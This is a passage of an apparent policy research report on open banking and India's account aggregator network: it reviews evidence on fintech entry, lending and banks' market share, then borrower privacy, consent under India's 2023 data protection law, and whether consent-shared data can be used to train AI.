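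The main measure of accuracy is how often the model rates a borrower who fell behind as riskier than one who did not. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect model scores 100%. Adding payment histories to what the lender already had raised the score by 5 percentage points. The lender gained about as much from its own "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impressions, which Rishabh inferred partly from the terms of each loan. Only 29% of the gain from payment histories repeated the soft information.

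After the loan was made, payment records also improved predictions of trouble within 120 days. Individual transactions predicted defaults better than monthly totals, so a lender that wants the most accurate score has a reason to ask for the most revealing data. For fintech loans that borrowers repay out of their sales, payment histories could replace the credit bureau's file, but borrowers were more likely to behave badly once they had the money. For example, a shopkeeper could ask customers to pay in a way that isn't recorded.

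Five points is a useful improvement, and it supports the lending models' assumption that transaction records reveal risk. But Rishabh measured prediction, not competition, and his data covers businesses that had already obtained loans, so it is weaker evidence about those that lenders reject. The bank in his setting was also the incumbent and lacked the payment histories, so it would have gained if they had moved freely.

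There is some evidence from American mortgages that banks use information only they can see. Babina and colleagues report that non-bank mortgage lenders overwhelmingly rely on standard credit scores, while banks much more often use their own models. Banks' rates also vary more than non-banks' rates do among borrowers who look alike on paper.

### New firms do enter

The broadest evidence on entry comes from the same team's 2025 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. The team collected open banking policies for 168 countries. By October 2021, regulators in 80 of these had taken some step towards open banking, and 49 countries had adopted their main policies.

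In a January 2024 working paper, Babina and colleagues tested whether open banking policies attracted new firms. They counted venture capital investments in financial start-ups from 2011 to 2021 in 21 countries with good enough records. Because countries adopted open banking at different times, the study could compare each one with others in its region that had not yet done so. After adoption, the number of deals rose by a third and the amount invested doubled. Investment had not been growing faster in the adopting countries beforehand.

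The pattern across products is also consistent with incumbents losing their data advantage. In Babina and colleagues' later breakdown, venture activity roughly doubled among start-ups in lending and rose by about three quarters among those in consumer finance. The estimated increase in payments was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Activity did not change in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, where bank records are of little use.

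However, the 21 countries represent at most a dozen separate policy decisions, because ten belong to the EU, which adopted open banking through a single directive and which the study treats as one case. Some of the countries had made no such decision by 2021. Countries where more people were comfortable sharing data with fintechs also adopted these policies sooner and saw more investment afterwards, so growing public comfort with fintechs might explain both the policies and the investment. Venture investment also reflects what investors expect to earn, so some of these start-ups may never have won many customers.

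Ma's *Open Banking and Competition in Banks and Fintech* comes closer to measuring customers. It follows the 1,000 most downloaded finance apps in the UK and in each of 19 EU countries. Under European rules, a company needs authorisation to fetch bank data directly, and authorisation takes effect country by country. Ma therefore compared the same app in the same month in countries where its owner was authorised and countries where it was not, so an update that improved the app everywhere could not explain a difference between them.

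Authorisation raised an app's downloads by 17.4% and its revenue by 19.5%. Monthly users rose by 19.2% and revenue per user by 3%, so most of the revenue gain came from having more users. Start-ups gained more than older fintechs. Apps without authorisation that connected through an authorised company also grew, but by less.

Companies apply for authorisation in the countries where they intend to expand. If they launch local features or hire local staff there at the same time, Ma's method would attribute the results to open banking. Ma controls for each app's advertising in each country and finds no sign that apps were growing faster in those countries before authorisation, but this cannot fully remove the problem. The download and revenue figures are also a market research company's estimates, and they omit purchases made on a company's website. Still, the venture data and the app data have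 different flaws and support the same conclusion, so the evidence that data sharing brings in new firms is fairly strong.

### More lending to some British firms

The best evidence on lending comes from a UK scheme that required the nine largest banks to share a firm's account records with other lenders if the firm agreed and had annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues studied firms with sales between £10 million and £40 million in 2016. They compared how borrowing changed for firms above and below the limit between the three years before sharing began in 2017 and the first three years of sharing.

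In an average year, 53 of every 1,000 firms borrowed from a lender they had not used in the previous three years. The scheme raised that number by about 15, or 29%, for eligible firms.

Two details suggest that access to the records caused the effect. It appeared only among firms that were customers of the nine banks required to share data, and most of the new lenders were non-banks, which had previously lacked that data. Interest costs then fell for eligible firms that found a new non-bank lender, although this compares them with firms that did not find one.

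The scheme had no measurable benefit for firms without earlier loans. This matches Babina and colleagues' model, in which people who already look creditworthy gain the most. A firm with a healthy account had probably already convinced its own bank that it was creditworthy, and the scheme let it convince other lenders too. That means more competition for the same borrowers, which is a disappointing result for regulators who hoped to reach excluded ones.

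With sales of £10 million a year, these firms are also large compared with those that most open banking policies are aimed at. The data covers only loans secured on a firm's assets, though most loans to small British firms are of that kind. And a firm that finds a new lender may keep borrowing from its old one, so the result does not show that any bank lost business.

Evidence on British consumers is weaker. In a 2020 Financial Conduct Authority survey of 4,310 people, 8.6% used open banking for financial advice and 5.5% used it for credit. Those who used it for credit were more than 10 percentage points more likely to have a credit card or a personal loan than similar people who did not. The gap did not appear for student loans, which do not depend on a person's finances. But people who want to borrow are more likely to sign up for a service that helps them borrow, and a survey taken at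 one time cannot separate this from any effect of open banking on access to credit.

This survey gives mixed evidence on the prediction that safer borrowers share more readily. People with jobs were more likely to use open banking, as the theory suggests, but so were people who had missed bill payments. Ma's review of earlier research describes a similar result from a German loan platform, where riskier borrowers shared their bank data more often, perhaps because they had more need to. People with excellent credit scores can get loans without showing their bank statements. The prediction compares people with the same score, so the German result does not quite test it.

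There is less support for the prediction that banks will respond by asking for more collateral. According to Ma, a separate study by Yu (2024), which also uses an eligibility cutoff among British firms, found that data sharing eased collateral constraints on small businesses.

### Who gained from India's payment system

India's boom in digital payments has produced the most detailed evidence on who gains when a country's financial records become digital. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which opened to the public nationwide in November 2016, lets people send money instantly and for free between accounts at different banks, using any of several apps. Every payment leaves a record, including payments by people who used to deal in cash.

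*Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses monthly data on every consumer loan reported to India's largest credit bureau from October 2015 to January 2019, grouped into about 12,600 postal areas. It compares lending in areas of the same district where banks that joined UPI early held a high or low share of deposit accounts. Before UPI, the two kinds of area had similar levels and growth of lending.

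The table shows newer estimates of the extra loans per month in an area where every account was at an early bank, compared with an area where none was. The estimates come from a lecture by one of the economists, Puri (2025), in *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing*.

| | Banks | Fintech lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loans a month, all borrowers | 11.6 | 3.0 |
| To borrowers with good credit scores | 9.2 | 1.0 |
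| To borrowers with poor credit scores | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| To new-to-credit borrowers | 0.1 (could be zero) | 0.8 |
| Average size of the extra loans | 167,000 rupees | 18,000 rupees |
| Share of the extra lending by value | 97% | 3% |

Banks, the incumbents, accounted for almost all of the extra lending by value, mainly to people who could already borrow. Fintechs made nearly all of the extra loans to first-time borrowers. The abstract of *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, states that "only fintechs extended credit to new-to-credit customers". That is true of the extra loans, but after UPI arrived, banks still made about 19 loans a month to first-time borrowers in the average area, compared with 2 from fintechs.

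Fintechs' share of the number of loans rose from about 0.1% before UPI to 7% afterwards, although not all of that rise was due to UPI. By value, they made about 1% of loans over the whole period. New lenders entered the market and lending grew, but incumbents still lent nearly all the money. Defaults, defined as loans that fell 90 days behind within a year, did not rise. This suggests that the new lenders had found creditworthy people who had been overlooked.

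There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. First, the estimates changed a great deal between versions of the paper. In the May 2025 version, areas above the median had 67% more loans than areas below it. The November figures imply an increase of only 25%, even though they compare areas with full exposure to areas with none, which is a bigger contrast. The direction of the result and the split between banks and fintechs have held. Second, the large multiples in the May version, such as an 81-fold increase in the number of fintech loans, start from almost nothing, since fintechs made about one loan every 14 months in an average area before UPI.

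The method also shows only how some areas did compared with others, so nobody can add up the effects into a national total. The government withdrew 86% of India's cash in the month that UPI launched, which suddenly pushed many people into digital payments, but Puri reports that the results barely change after allowing for how close each area was to a vault that supplied new banknotes.

### Have banks shrunk?

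None of the evidence so far shows banks losing much of their market. The second half of Ma's paper looks most directly for such a loss, using European banks' accounts. Ma measured each bank's exposure to the new competition by comparing the description of its app in 2018 with the descriptions of authorised fintech apps in 2023, and counted a bank as highly exposed if the similarity was above average.

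After open banking began, highly exposed banks' loans fell by 12.5% compared with those of other banks, and their deposits fell by 9.3%. The declines were concentrated in large banks, while smaller banks were mostly unaffected, as one would expect if the largest banks had the most to lose from sharing their records. But the exposed banks remained about as profitable as before. Their costs fell by more than their income did, and they moved money from loans into other assets.

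This evidence is suggestive but has several problems. A bank whose app resembles a fintech app probably differs from the rest in other ways, for example by serving younger customers in cities, and such banks may have fared differently after 2018 for reasons unrelated to data. Because the measure uses fintech apps from 2023, it also reflects where fintechs chose to compete, and they may have chosen services that banks were already giving up. Most importantly, Ma compared banks with other banks. If the exposed banks lost loans to less exposed ones, banks as a whole would have lost nothing.

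Ma also tested whether banks' own apps lost users, but the results changed sign depending on the method. She then looked at app-store rankings, where bank apps fell by 3.3% on average after open banking, or from 100th place to about 103rd. This drop is small, and the ranking result deserves less weight because she chose that measure after the first one gave no clear answer.

In World Bank household surveys, people in countries that had adopted open banking became less likely to borrow from formal financial institutions and more likely to borrow from informal sources, especially if they had lower incomes. Ma takes this as a sign that fintechs were replacing banks. But she notes that the categories are ambiguous, and an informal source could just as well be a relative or a moneylender.

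A smaller share for incumbents has the least support of the three outcomes. Researchers have good evidence of entry, and evidence of more lending in two quite different settings. They have one study in which some large banks shrank relative to others, but it cannot show who took the business.

### Why the payment study cannot stand in for the aggregators

No published study appears to isolate the effect of India's account aggregators on lending or competition. The nearest substitute is the UPI study, which is also from India and also looks at records that help people borrow, but it is a poor one for four reasons.

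The dates do not fit. The loan data ends in January 2019, and the aggregator network opened in September 2021.

UPI also created records for people who had none, whereas an aggregator carries records that already exist. The extra fintech loans to new-to-credit borrowers were concentrated in areas where many people had recently opened their first bank account through a government programme, and cheap mobile internet made the effect stronger. These people gained a financial history, but the study cannot show how much less they would have benefited if that history had stayed with one bank.

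The UPI study's evidence on data sharing comes from a different system. From 2018 the Reserve Bank allowed banks to offer Open APIs, standard connections that let other institutions request a customer's payment records with her consent. Banks adopted them voluntarily, at different times. In areas with heavy exposure to UPI, Alok and colleagues found that lending rose about three times as much where many deposits were at banks with these connections. The connections had no effect in areas without much exposure to UPI, presumably because customers there had little to share. This is the most encouraging result in the literature for the designers of the aggregator network. But these connections did not involve a licensed intermediary or a standard consent artefact, and banks that choose to open their records may differ from banks that are required to. The abstract of the revised paper does not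 mention data sharing.

Finally, a lender could often see payment records without any data sharing. Some companies that offered UPI payments also arranged loans, and could use what they had learned from their own customers. Alok and colleagues examined one such fintech, which lent to roadside kiosk owners between 2020 and 2023. Kiosks with more UPI sales received better internal credit scores and larger loans at lower rates. The fintech could see those sales because the kiosks used its payment codes, so this data advantage was its own.

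A direct study should be possible, because banks connected to the aggregator network at different times and credit bureaus hold loan records by postal area. Researchers could repeat the UPI method by comparing areas whose banks connected early with areas whose banks connected late. The main difficulty is that connecting a bank does little until its customers link their accounts, and fewer than one in ten accounts are linked, so any effect in the early years might be too small to detect.

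### Does the network remove banks' privileged access?

Without such a study, the strongest claims about the network come from the body that runs it. Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Impact Report H1 FY26*, also titled *Credit Reimagined*, argues that banks used to benefit from deep relationships with existing customers, while non-bank lenders had only indirect or patchy access to borrowers' records. It says the network "removes this structural asymmetry", but the next sentence claims only that the network reduces banks' data leverage "to a large extent". The report says lenders will then have to compete on speed, efficiency and convenience.

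The report's evidence is that non-bank lenders account for 92.7% of lenders' use of the network. This shows that they can now read bank records and want to, but not that this access wins them customers from banks. In a Sahamati poll, 17 of 19 lenders said the network had moderately or significantly improved their ability to judge borrowers. But Sahamati sent the poll by email and WhatsApp to lenders already using the network, and it measured their opinions of the tool.

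Banks' growing use of the network complicates the claim that incumbents are losing their data advantage. Sahamati estimates that banks' share of lending through the network, by value, rose from 27% to 47.3% between the first and second halves of FY26, while non-bank lending through it grew by only about 16%. The survey method may exaggerate the increase, but if the network were taking business from banks, their share of its lending would probably not be rising.

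This does not quite refute Sahamati. A bank can already read the accounts it holds, so when it requests records through the network, it is normally looking at an account at another bank. The growth in bank lending therefore suggests that banks are increasingly lending to each other's depositors, or at least to people who keep some of their money elsewhere. That would weaken each bank's hold over its own customers, which is the advantage Sahamati means, but banks as a group would still have as much of the market as before. The model by He and colleagues allows for this, since its borrowers gain when two lenders of similar ability can read the same records, whatever kind of lenders they are.

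Sahamati could test the idea by asking lenders how many of their borrowers keep their main account at another institution, and whether those borrowers pay more than the lender's own depositors with the same credit score. If they pay about the same, the data advantage has shrunk. Until someone publishes such figures, the fairest judgement is that the network gives rivals access to records that were once closed to them, and that its effect on the banks' position is unknown. The network carried only 8.4% of India's retail and small-business lending by value in FY26, so even a large effect on those loans would barely change the market as a whole.

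### Credit scores and AI capability

All of these studies concern loans, finance apps or investment in financial companies. None measures whether a company that received shared data built a better general-purpose AI model, or whether it trained one at all.

Rishabh's results come closest to measuring what data does for a model. His random forest became noticeably better at one task, predicting late payments among small businesses. That is a real gain in AI as a lender would use the term. But random forests are an old, modest technique that can run on an ordinary computer, so the gain is not evidence about the most capable models.

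Ma found that apps whose descriptions included terms such as "machine learning", "analytics" and "personalization" gained more downloads and active users from open banking than other apps did. The gain in their revenue was smaller. This fits the idea that shared data is worth more to firms with the tools to use it, although a company can mention machine learning in its app description without using it much.

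If this is right, it helps a start-up with good software catch up with a bank that has poor software, but it also helps a large bank that invests heavily in AI. Babina and colleagues cite separate research, also led by Babina, which found that larger firms benefit more from investing in AI and that industries using more AI become more concentrated. They read this as a reason to open up data, because larger firms generate more of it. But large firms might instead gain more because they can afford better engineers and more computing power, in which case sharing records would help their rivals much less.

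## What do people give up in privacy, and does consent protect them?

The account aggregator network lets more companies see records that only one bank used to see. How much privacy borrowers lose depends partly on what data lenders asked for before, and some Indian lenders asked for a lot.

### Compared with what it replaced

| Method | What the lender gets | How long access lasts | What the borrower can do later |
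|---|---|---|---|
| Net-banking password | Everything in the account | Until she changes the password | Change the password |
| Permission to read text messages | Bank alerts, mixed with her other messages | Until she removes the permission | Remove the permission |
| Permission to read call logs | Whom she calls and how often | Until she removes the permission | Remove the permission |
| PDF statement | The pages she uploads | One file, which the lender can copy | Nothing |
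| Account aggregator | Records from the accounts she picks, for a stated period | Until the consent expires | Stop further fetches |

The network is clearly better for privacy than methods that expose a borrower's phone or her whole account. This is Sahamati's main privacy argument, and the fall in password logins at one technology company supports it.

A PDF covers a fixed period, so a lender that wants later records has to ask the borrower again. With a monitoring consent, the lender can keep collecting new records without asking again. Borrowers who used to hand over their passwords have probably gained privacy from consent-managed sharing, but those who would have uploaded a PDF may have lost some.

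### Can a borrower refuse?

India's main privacy law, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), sets a high standard for consent, although its consent rules do not take effect until May 2027. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a user's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app can provide its service without them.

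By that test, a lender could hardly justify collecting call logs, but it could argue that it needs a bank statement to judge whether someone can repay. The Act does not specify whether the lender may turn away an applicant who refuses to share it. CGAP's survey found that some lenders already make sharing a condition of the loan.

Lenders asked for proof of income long before the network existed, and requiring it is not in itself coercion. But some borrowers have less choice than others. According to Sahamati, non-bank lenders offering small personal loans ask for bank records when a customer wants to borrow more or has failed to qualify on other data. A customer who wants a bigger loan can settle for a smaller one, but one who has failed to qualify must share her records or go without a loan. Lenders may also treat a refusal to share records as a bad sign.

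The choice to withdraw consent is no easier. The Act requires a company to make withdrawing consent about as easy as giving it, but the customer bears the consequences. In the Act's example, an online shop may stop taking orders from a customer who withdraws consent. The Act gives no example about a loan, so it is unclear whether a lender could raise the rate or demand early repayment from a borrower who withdrew consent to account monitoring.

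### Does she know what she has agreed to?

The survey evidence mostly measures satisfaction. The people CGAP found willing to share their data mainly cited convenience and trust in the lender. Most (79%) thought the Reserve Bank's campaigns had effectively built awareness and trust, and most borrowers who used the network rated the experience highly. None of these answers shows whether people knew which records they had shared, or for how long.

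Even a borrower who tries to understand the terms can easily misread them. She could reasonably take a "data life" of one month to mean that the lender will have none of her data after a month, even though monitoring brings in newer files until the loan ends.

From May 2027, each consent request must come with a plain-language notice that can be understood on its own and lists the data, the purpose and the service the data makes possible. Customers must be able to read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution, which would address the complaint that consent screens are largely in English. People who consented before that date will get a notice as soon as practicable, but the company may keep using their data until they object.

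Better notices do little to reduce the number of requests. iSPIRT, which designed the consent artefact, now warns that relying too heavily on consent can lead people to click through requests without understanding them.

### After the file arrives

Encryption protects the shop assistant's statement on its way to the lender, but the lender then has a readable copy. iSPIRT's volunteers point out that neither a customer nor her bank can see whether the lender uses the data only to compute a credit score or also to look for products to sell her. They also can't see whether it keeps the file too long or combines it with other data. "Consent defines permission", the volunteers write, but there are "no technical means to ensure that consent is respected".

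iSPIRT has a product to promote here, a confidential clean room that would run the lender's model without showing the lender the data. But the network's own designers have little reason to invent a flaw in it.

One of the new privacy rules may make the problem slightly worse. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require a company to keep personal data, and the logs of how it used the data, for at least a year after using it. In the rules' example, an e-book shop must keep a customer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. If the rule also covers bank statements, a lender that monitors a loan will have to keep each file for a year instead of the month that Sahamati's template allows. It may keep the files only for purposes listed in the rules, but a thief could still steal them.

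If that happens, the lender will have to tell every affected customer without delay and give the authorities a detailed account within 72 hours. For now, once the lender has the data, customers are protected by the lender's promise, backed by the Reserve Bank's supervision.

### Monitoring and collections

Lenders already use the records for more than deciding whether to lend. Of the 16 lenders in Sahamati's survey for the first half of FY26, 12 had set up the network to monitor borrowers after paying out the loan, and 7 used it in recovering overdue debts.

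The survey counted lenders that had enabled each use, so the number of borrowers affected is unknown. Smaller lenders may do much less, but monitoring is normal among the heaviest users.

Sahamati wants lenders to move from a single check towards "a more continuous understanding of borrower behaviour". It expects this to make loans safer and to help people whom lenders consider risky. It also expects the data to help lenders decide which borrowers to pursue first when collecting debts.

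A lender that sees a borrower's salary stop could offer her more time before she misses a payment. It could also see when her salary arrives and demand payment before she pays the rent. Both uses count as collections, and the purpose field in the consent artefact does not distinguish between them.

Monitoring has its own purpose code, so a lender that asks for it openly is not misusing the data. Consent is weak here because lenders can ask for permission to monitor when the borrower most wants the loan, and she may agree to years of access to get an answer that day.

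### What happened when a lender lost its call logs

Limiting what lenders can see after they lend may also affect whom they lend to. The best Indian evidence is *When Privacy Protects but Excludes*, by Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, which studied one of the country's largest digital lenders. The lender used to collect applicants' call logs through its app and could work out from them who mattered to each borrower. If a borrower fell behind, a collection agent could contact their friends, relatives or colleagues. The economists call this social collateral, because borrowers who did not pay risked embarrassment in front of people they knew.

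On 1 January 2019, a change in Google's privacy policy cut off the lender's access to call logs on Android phones. The change did not affect iPhone users, who could borrow from the same lender on the same terms. The economists had every application made between 2017 and 2022, including the type of phone, and linked the applications to credit bureau records covering all formal lenders.

The economists compared the change in outcomes for Android applicants with the change for iPhone applicants who applied in the same postal area and month for loans with the same purpose. Outcomes for the two groups had moved in parallel before 2019. As a second test, the economists looked at Android users alone, day by day around the cut-off, so that the result did not depend on iPhone users being a good comparison.

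| Outcome for Android applicants | Change after the restriction |
|---|---|
| Applications | Up about 26% |
| Chance of approval | Down 16 to 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate |
| Interest rates and length of loans | Almost none |
| Defaults | None that the study could detect |

The economists argue that people applied more because they no longer had to hand over their call logs, and that the lender became pickier because it had lost a way to make people repay. The applicants' incomes and credit scores had barely changed, so a worse pool of applicants does not explain the rejections.

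These figures imply that the number of loans fell much less than the chance of getting one. If the lender used to receive 100 Android applications and approve about 68, it would now receive 126 and approve about 51% of them, or 64. This rough calculation suggests that the restriction mainly changed who got loans.

Loan approval rates fell most for applicants who were young, poor or borrowing for the first time, and for those from Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and other groups that Indian law classes as disadvantaged. Applicants with a credit history, or an earlier loan from the same lender, were largely unaffected.

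Four years later, affected applicants were still 2.2 percentage points less likely to have obtained any formal credit. The economists also estimate that approval by this lender raised a person's chance of later formal credit by 13.7 points. The two estimates are consistent if the 2.2-point figure is an average over everyone who applied after the change. Only about 16 in 100 of those applicants lost a loan because of it, and 2.2 divided by 0.16 is about 13.7.

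The larger estimate assumes that the restriction affected people's later borrowing only by changing whether this lender approved them. The four years also include the pandemic, which may have hurt Android users more than iPhone users, who tend to be richer.

The study then uses a model to weigh the gains against the losses. The model values keeping call logs private at 14.3% of a month's income. It estimates that borrowers as a whole ended up 0.53% better off, while the lender's profit fell by 15%. Almost all of the borrowers' gain comes from privacy, which the model values equally for every potential borrower. The loss from missed loans falls on a much smaller group and averages only 0.03% across everyone.

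The model estimates the value of privacy from the rise in applications. If some people applied for another reason, such as a shorter form, that estimate is too high. On the other hand, the model covers only borrowers, so it leaves out the benefit to friends and relatives who no longer got calls from debt collectors.

### What this means for bank records

A bank statement mainly shows whether someone can afford to repay, whereas this lender valued call logs because they let it pressure borrowers after lending to them. The fall in approvals is therefore not an estimate of what would happen if lenders lost access to bank records. Bank data shared with consent might even help the people the restriction excluded, since a first-time borrower could use it to show a steady income. But the network opened more than two and a half years after the restriction, too late to soften its first effects.

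Google also removed the data for everyone at once, whereas under the network each borrower decides whether to share her data, so the study cannot show what happens when some share and others refuse.

Two of its findings do seem relevant. People changed their behaviour when a lender stopped asking for something they considered private, which is stronger evidence that people care about privacy than a survey would be. Data can also be valuable to a lender because it helps collect debts. If regulators stopped lenders from using bank records to collect debts, some lenders might reject more of the applicants they are least sure about. That risk deserves attention in any reform, although this study doesn't show how large the effect would be.

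Bank records can also expose other people, as call logs did. An Indian bank statement usually names the people a customer sends money to, so a collector could work out who she is close to. The purpose limit in the consent artefact might forbid this use, but the lender would still have the names.

### The law in December 2026

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government did not issue its rules until November 2025. Most of the Act is not yet in force.

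| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to investigate them |
| 13 May 2027 | Rules on consent, notices and security, people's rights over their data, and penalties |

A summary from PIB, the government's press office, lists consent and purpose limitation among the law's core principles. But no lender can yet be penalized under the Act for ignoring them. Until May, a borrower whose lender misuses her records must rely on the Reserve Bank's rules, Sahamati's code of conduct and any other law that applies.

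The Board that will enforce the Act still had no chairperson or members in mid-November. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, but an official said it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The delay already affects people with complaints, since courts were referring litigants to the Board in August (Chaudhary, *India's Data Protection Board*, 2026).

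Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, doubts that the Act guarantees the Board's independence, even if its seats are filled. The ministry is recruiting the members, and the Act lets the state use personal data without consent for purposes that include subsidies, national security and any function under law, so the Board may have to judge the government that chose it.

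The Act also defines a lawful purpose very broadly, as anything that no law expressly forbids. Law and Other Things' *The Consent Regime under DPDPA, 2023* argues that this creates a presumption in favour of whoever wants the data. For instance, a lender could ask for consent to use bank records for marketing, and this would count as lawful unless another rule prohibited it.

Another provision lets a company use data without consent if a person voluntarily provides it for a stated purpose and does not object. The Act's examples are a pharmacy that sends a receipt and an estate agent who looks for a flat. A lender might argue that the provision also covers a borrower who uploads her own PDF. That argument would be harder to make for data shared through the network, which creates a consent artefact every time.

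Parts of the law could still change. An association of 21 news organisations challenged it in the Supreme Court in October, and the minister in charge said he was open to amending it (Kumar, 2026, *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*). But the association's complaint is about journalism, so any amendment may not affect lending.

### Consent managers and account aggregators

The Act also creates the consent manager, a registered company through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent for any kind of personal data. The idea builds on DEPA and the account aggregators, as AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) explains. A consent manager must act on the individual's behalf. Like an aggregator, it is meant to be "data blind", according to ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026).

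Companies can now apply to become consent managers, but there may be nobody to approve them. The ministry has opened an online portal for applications, which the Board will assess (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the announcement named no Board members. In late November, Verma was still asking whether the Board was ready (*DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). Even a company that registers will have to wait until May, when people gain the right to act through a consent manager.

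The two roles overlap most in finance. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) describes both as controlling access to the same data under different eligibility rules. The Reserve Bank licenses aggregators and the Board registers consent managers, but both require the same minimum capital.

An aggregator may not need a second registration, because the Act defines a consent manager as someone registered with the Board, and an unregistered aggregator may fall outside that definition. An aggregator that wanted the second role might not be allowed to take it on, because the Reserve Bank bars aggregators from running any other business. Until the regulators settle this, a customer could end up managing consent for her bank records in one app and the rest of her consents in another, with different places to complain.

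Companies do not have to use consent managers. Mondaq's *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* says that some sectors, including finance and health, may adopt them anyway because consent managers offer a common way to move data between institutions.

### No right to move data

The Act does not give people a right to data portability. It gives them rights to access information about their data, to have the data corrected or erased, to complain, and to nominate someone to act for them after death or incapacity. Europeans can demand a machine-readable copy of their data under the GDPR, though the process can be slow. Indians will have no equivalent right, even after May 2027.

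A consent manager can therefore pass the shop assistant's permission to a company that holds her data, but the Act gives her no right to make that company send the data to a rival. She can move her bank records under the Reserve Bank's rules, but only if her bank has joined the network. To move her shopping history or chatbot conversations, she has to rely on whatever the company offers. So the Act may lead people to consent more carefully, but it does little to extend the network's effect on incumbents beyond finance.

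### How the designers reply

iSPIRT does not claim that consent is enough. It points out that NITI Aayog's 2020 draft had already warned against treating consent as the only defence against misuse. Its case for the artefact is that permission should be open, revocable, granular, auditable, notified to the customer and secure. A PDF offers almost none of this. Sahamati adds the fair-use templates, which give an aggregator grounds to reject an excessive request before any data moves.

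The new law strengthens one part of this defence by requiring a company to prove, if a dispute arises, that it gave notice and obtained consent. A lender that used the network will have a signed, dated record of the terms, and the customer will be able to find the same terms through her aggregator. These records should make it easier to catch a lender that fetched different data from what it requested.

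The artefact is much weaker evidence of what happened to the data afterwards. An inspector would need the lender's internal records to find that out. From May the rules will require companies to log who looks at personal data and to keep those logs for a year. The same requirement leaves the borrower's statement with the lender for longer, but it could also expose misuse. However, the lender keeps the logs itself, and they will protect borrowers only if a regulator checks them.

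## Can data shared by consent be used to train AI?

Very little of the data shared through India's account aggregator network could be used to train AI, and the network's designers never intended it to be. iSPIRT has helped the Indian government draft a separate system for AI training, which does not depend on asking each person for permission.

### Why loan files do not add up to a training set

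To train a model that predicts default, the shop assistant's lender would need thousands of bank statements, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid. If default means falling 90 days behind, the lender would have to wait at least three months to learn which borrowers defaulted. Sahamati's template for monitoring a loan allows a data life of one month, so the lender would have to delete each statement before it could label it.

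A lender might keep a summary of a customer's records, such as her average balance, instead of the records themselves. None of the fields that the Reserve Bank requires in a consent artefact covers such a summary, or a model trained on the records.

Purpose limits are another obstacle. The lender can decide on her loan without using her statement to improve its decisions about other people, so training would probably need separate consent under the new privacy law. A lender could reply that improving its credit model is part of assessing loans, and the law does not clearly settle the matter. According to an opinion article published by NDTV, neither the Act nor the 2025 draft rules explain how consent and purpose limits apply when personal data is used to train a model.

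An aggregator would be a more natural place to assemble a training set because it carries the records of all its users, but it cannot read them.

The records would also be an unrepresentative sample. They come from people who wanted a loan, had heard of the network or come across it in an app, and got through the consent screens. Lenders have repayment records only for the applicants they approve. A model trained on this data would have little information about the people lenders have always turned away, whom the network's designers most wanted to help.

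### A registry that missed its sickest patients

iSPIRT uses a Canadian example to show how individual consent can skew a dataset. The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network collected records of stroke patients from selected hospitals, and nurses asked each patient for permission. Among patients who joined, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not join.

The registry's researchers published those figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004. iSPIRT gives that as the year the consent requirement began, but nurses were already asking patients for consent in 2002. About 39% of eligible patients joined in the first phase and 51% in the second, so participation was low throughout, whereas iSPIRT describes a "collapse".

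Training only on data from patients who consent can skew a model's estimates. Suppose half of 1,000 patients consent. About 35 of those 500 die, as do about 108 of the other 500, so the true death rate is 14.3%. A model trained only on those who consented would put the risk at about 7%, less than half the true rate.

Most of the missing patients may not have objected to sharing their records. In *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry*, a follow-up on the same registry, nurses logged why patients did not take part. The reasons included language or communication barriers and early discharge, as well as refusal. *Selection bias in clinical stroke trials depending on ability to consent* found that patients who could consent were younger and had milder strokes. Those who could not were more likely to die, and many were probably unconscious or unable to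 speak.

The registry is therefore strong evidence against requiring a bedside signature for every record. It is weaker evidence about loan applicants, who can all consent by pressing a button, and weaker still about schemes that include everyone unless they object.

### What withdrawing consent cannot undo

If the shop assistant withdraws her consent, the lender eventually has to delete her files, but deleting them does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them.

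A toy model shows why this is hard to reverse. Let the whole model be a single number, w, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record x that it meets:

new w = w + ½(x − w)

Her record is 10, and the next two people's records are 4 and 6. The model moves to 5, then 4.5, then 5.25. Without her record, it would have moved to 2 and then 4. Subtracting the 5 that her record added would leave the model at 0.25 instead of 4, because each later step started from a value that her record had already changed.

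In this tiny model the engineer could calculate that her record's remaining influence is 1.25 and subtract it. A neural network may have billions of such numbers, and the right correction depends on every record that came after hers. iSPIRT says "machine unlearning" is an unsolved problem unless the developer retrains the model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars. It also notes that language models can memorise passages of their training data, and that attackers have extracted real names and phone numbers from them.

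This matters much less for the models lenders typically use. A lender can retrain a set of decision trees with little computation and leave out everyone who has withdrawn consent. But retraining requires the other borrowers' records, which the lender no longer has if it deleted them by the required dates.

### The government's draft

On 30 October 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a draft Handbook on DEPA for AI Training, prepared with iSPIRT. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) described it that evening, though webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) dates the launch to the next day.

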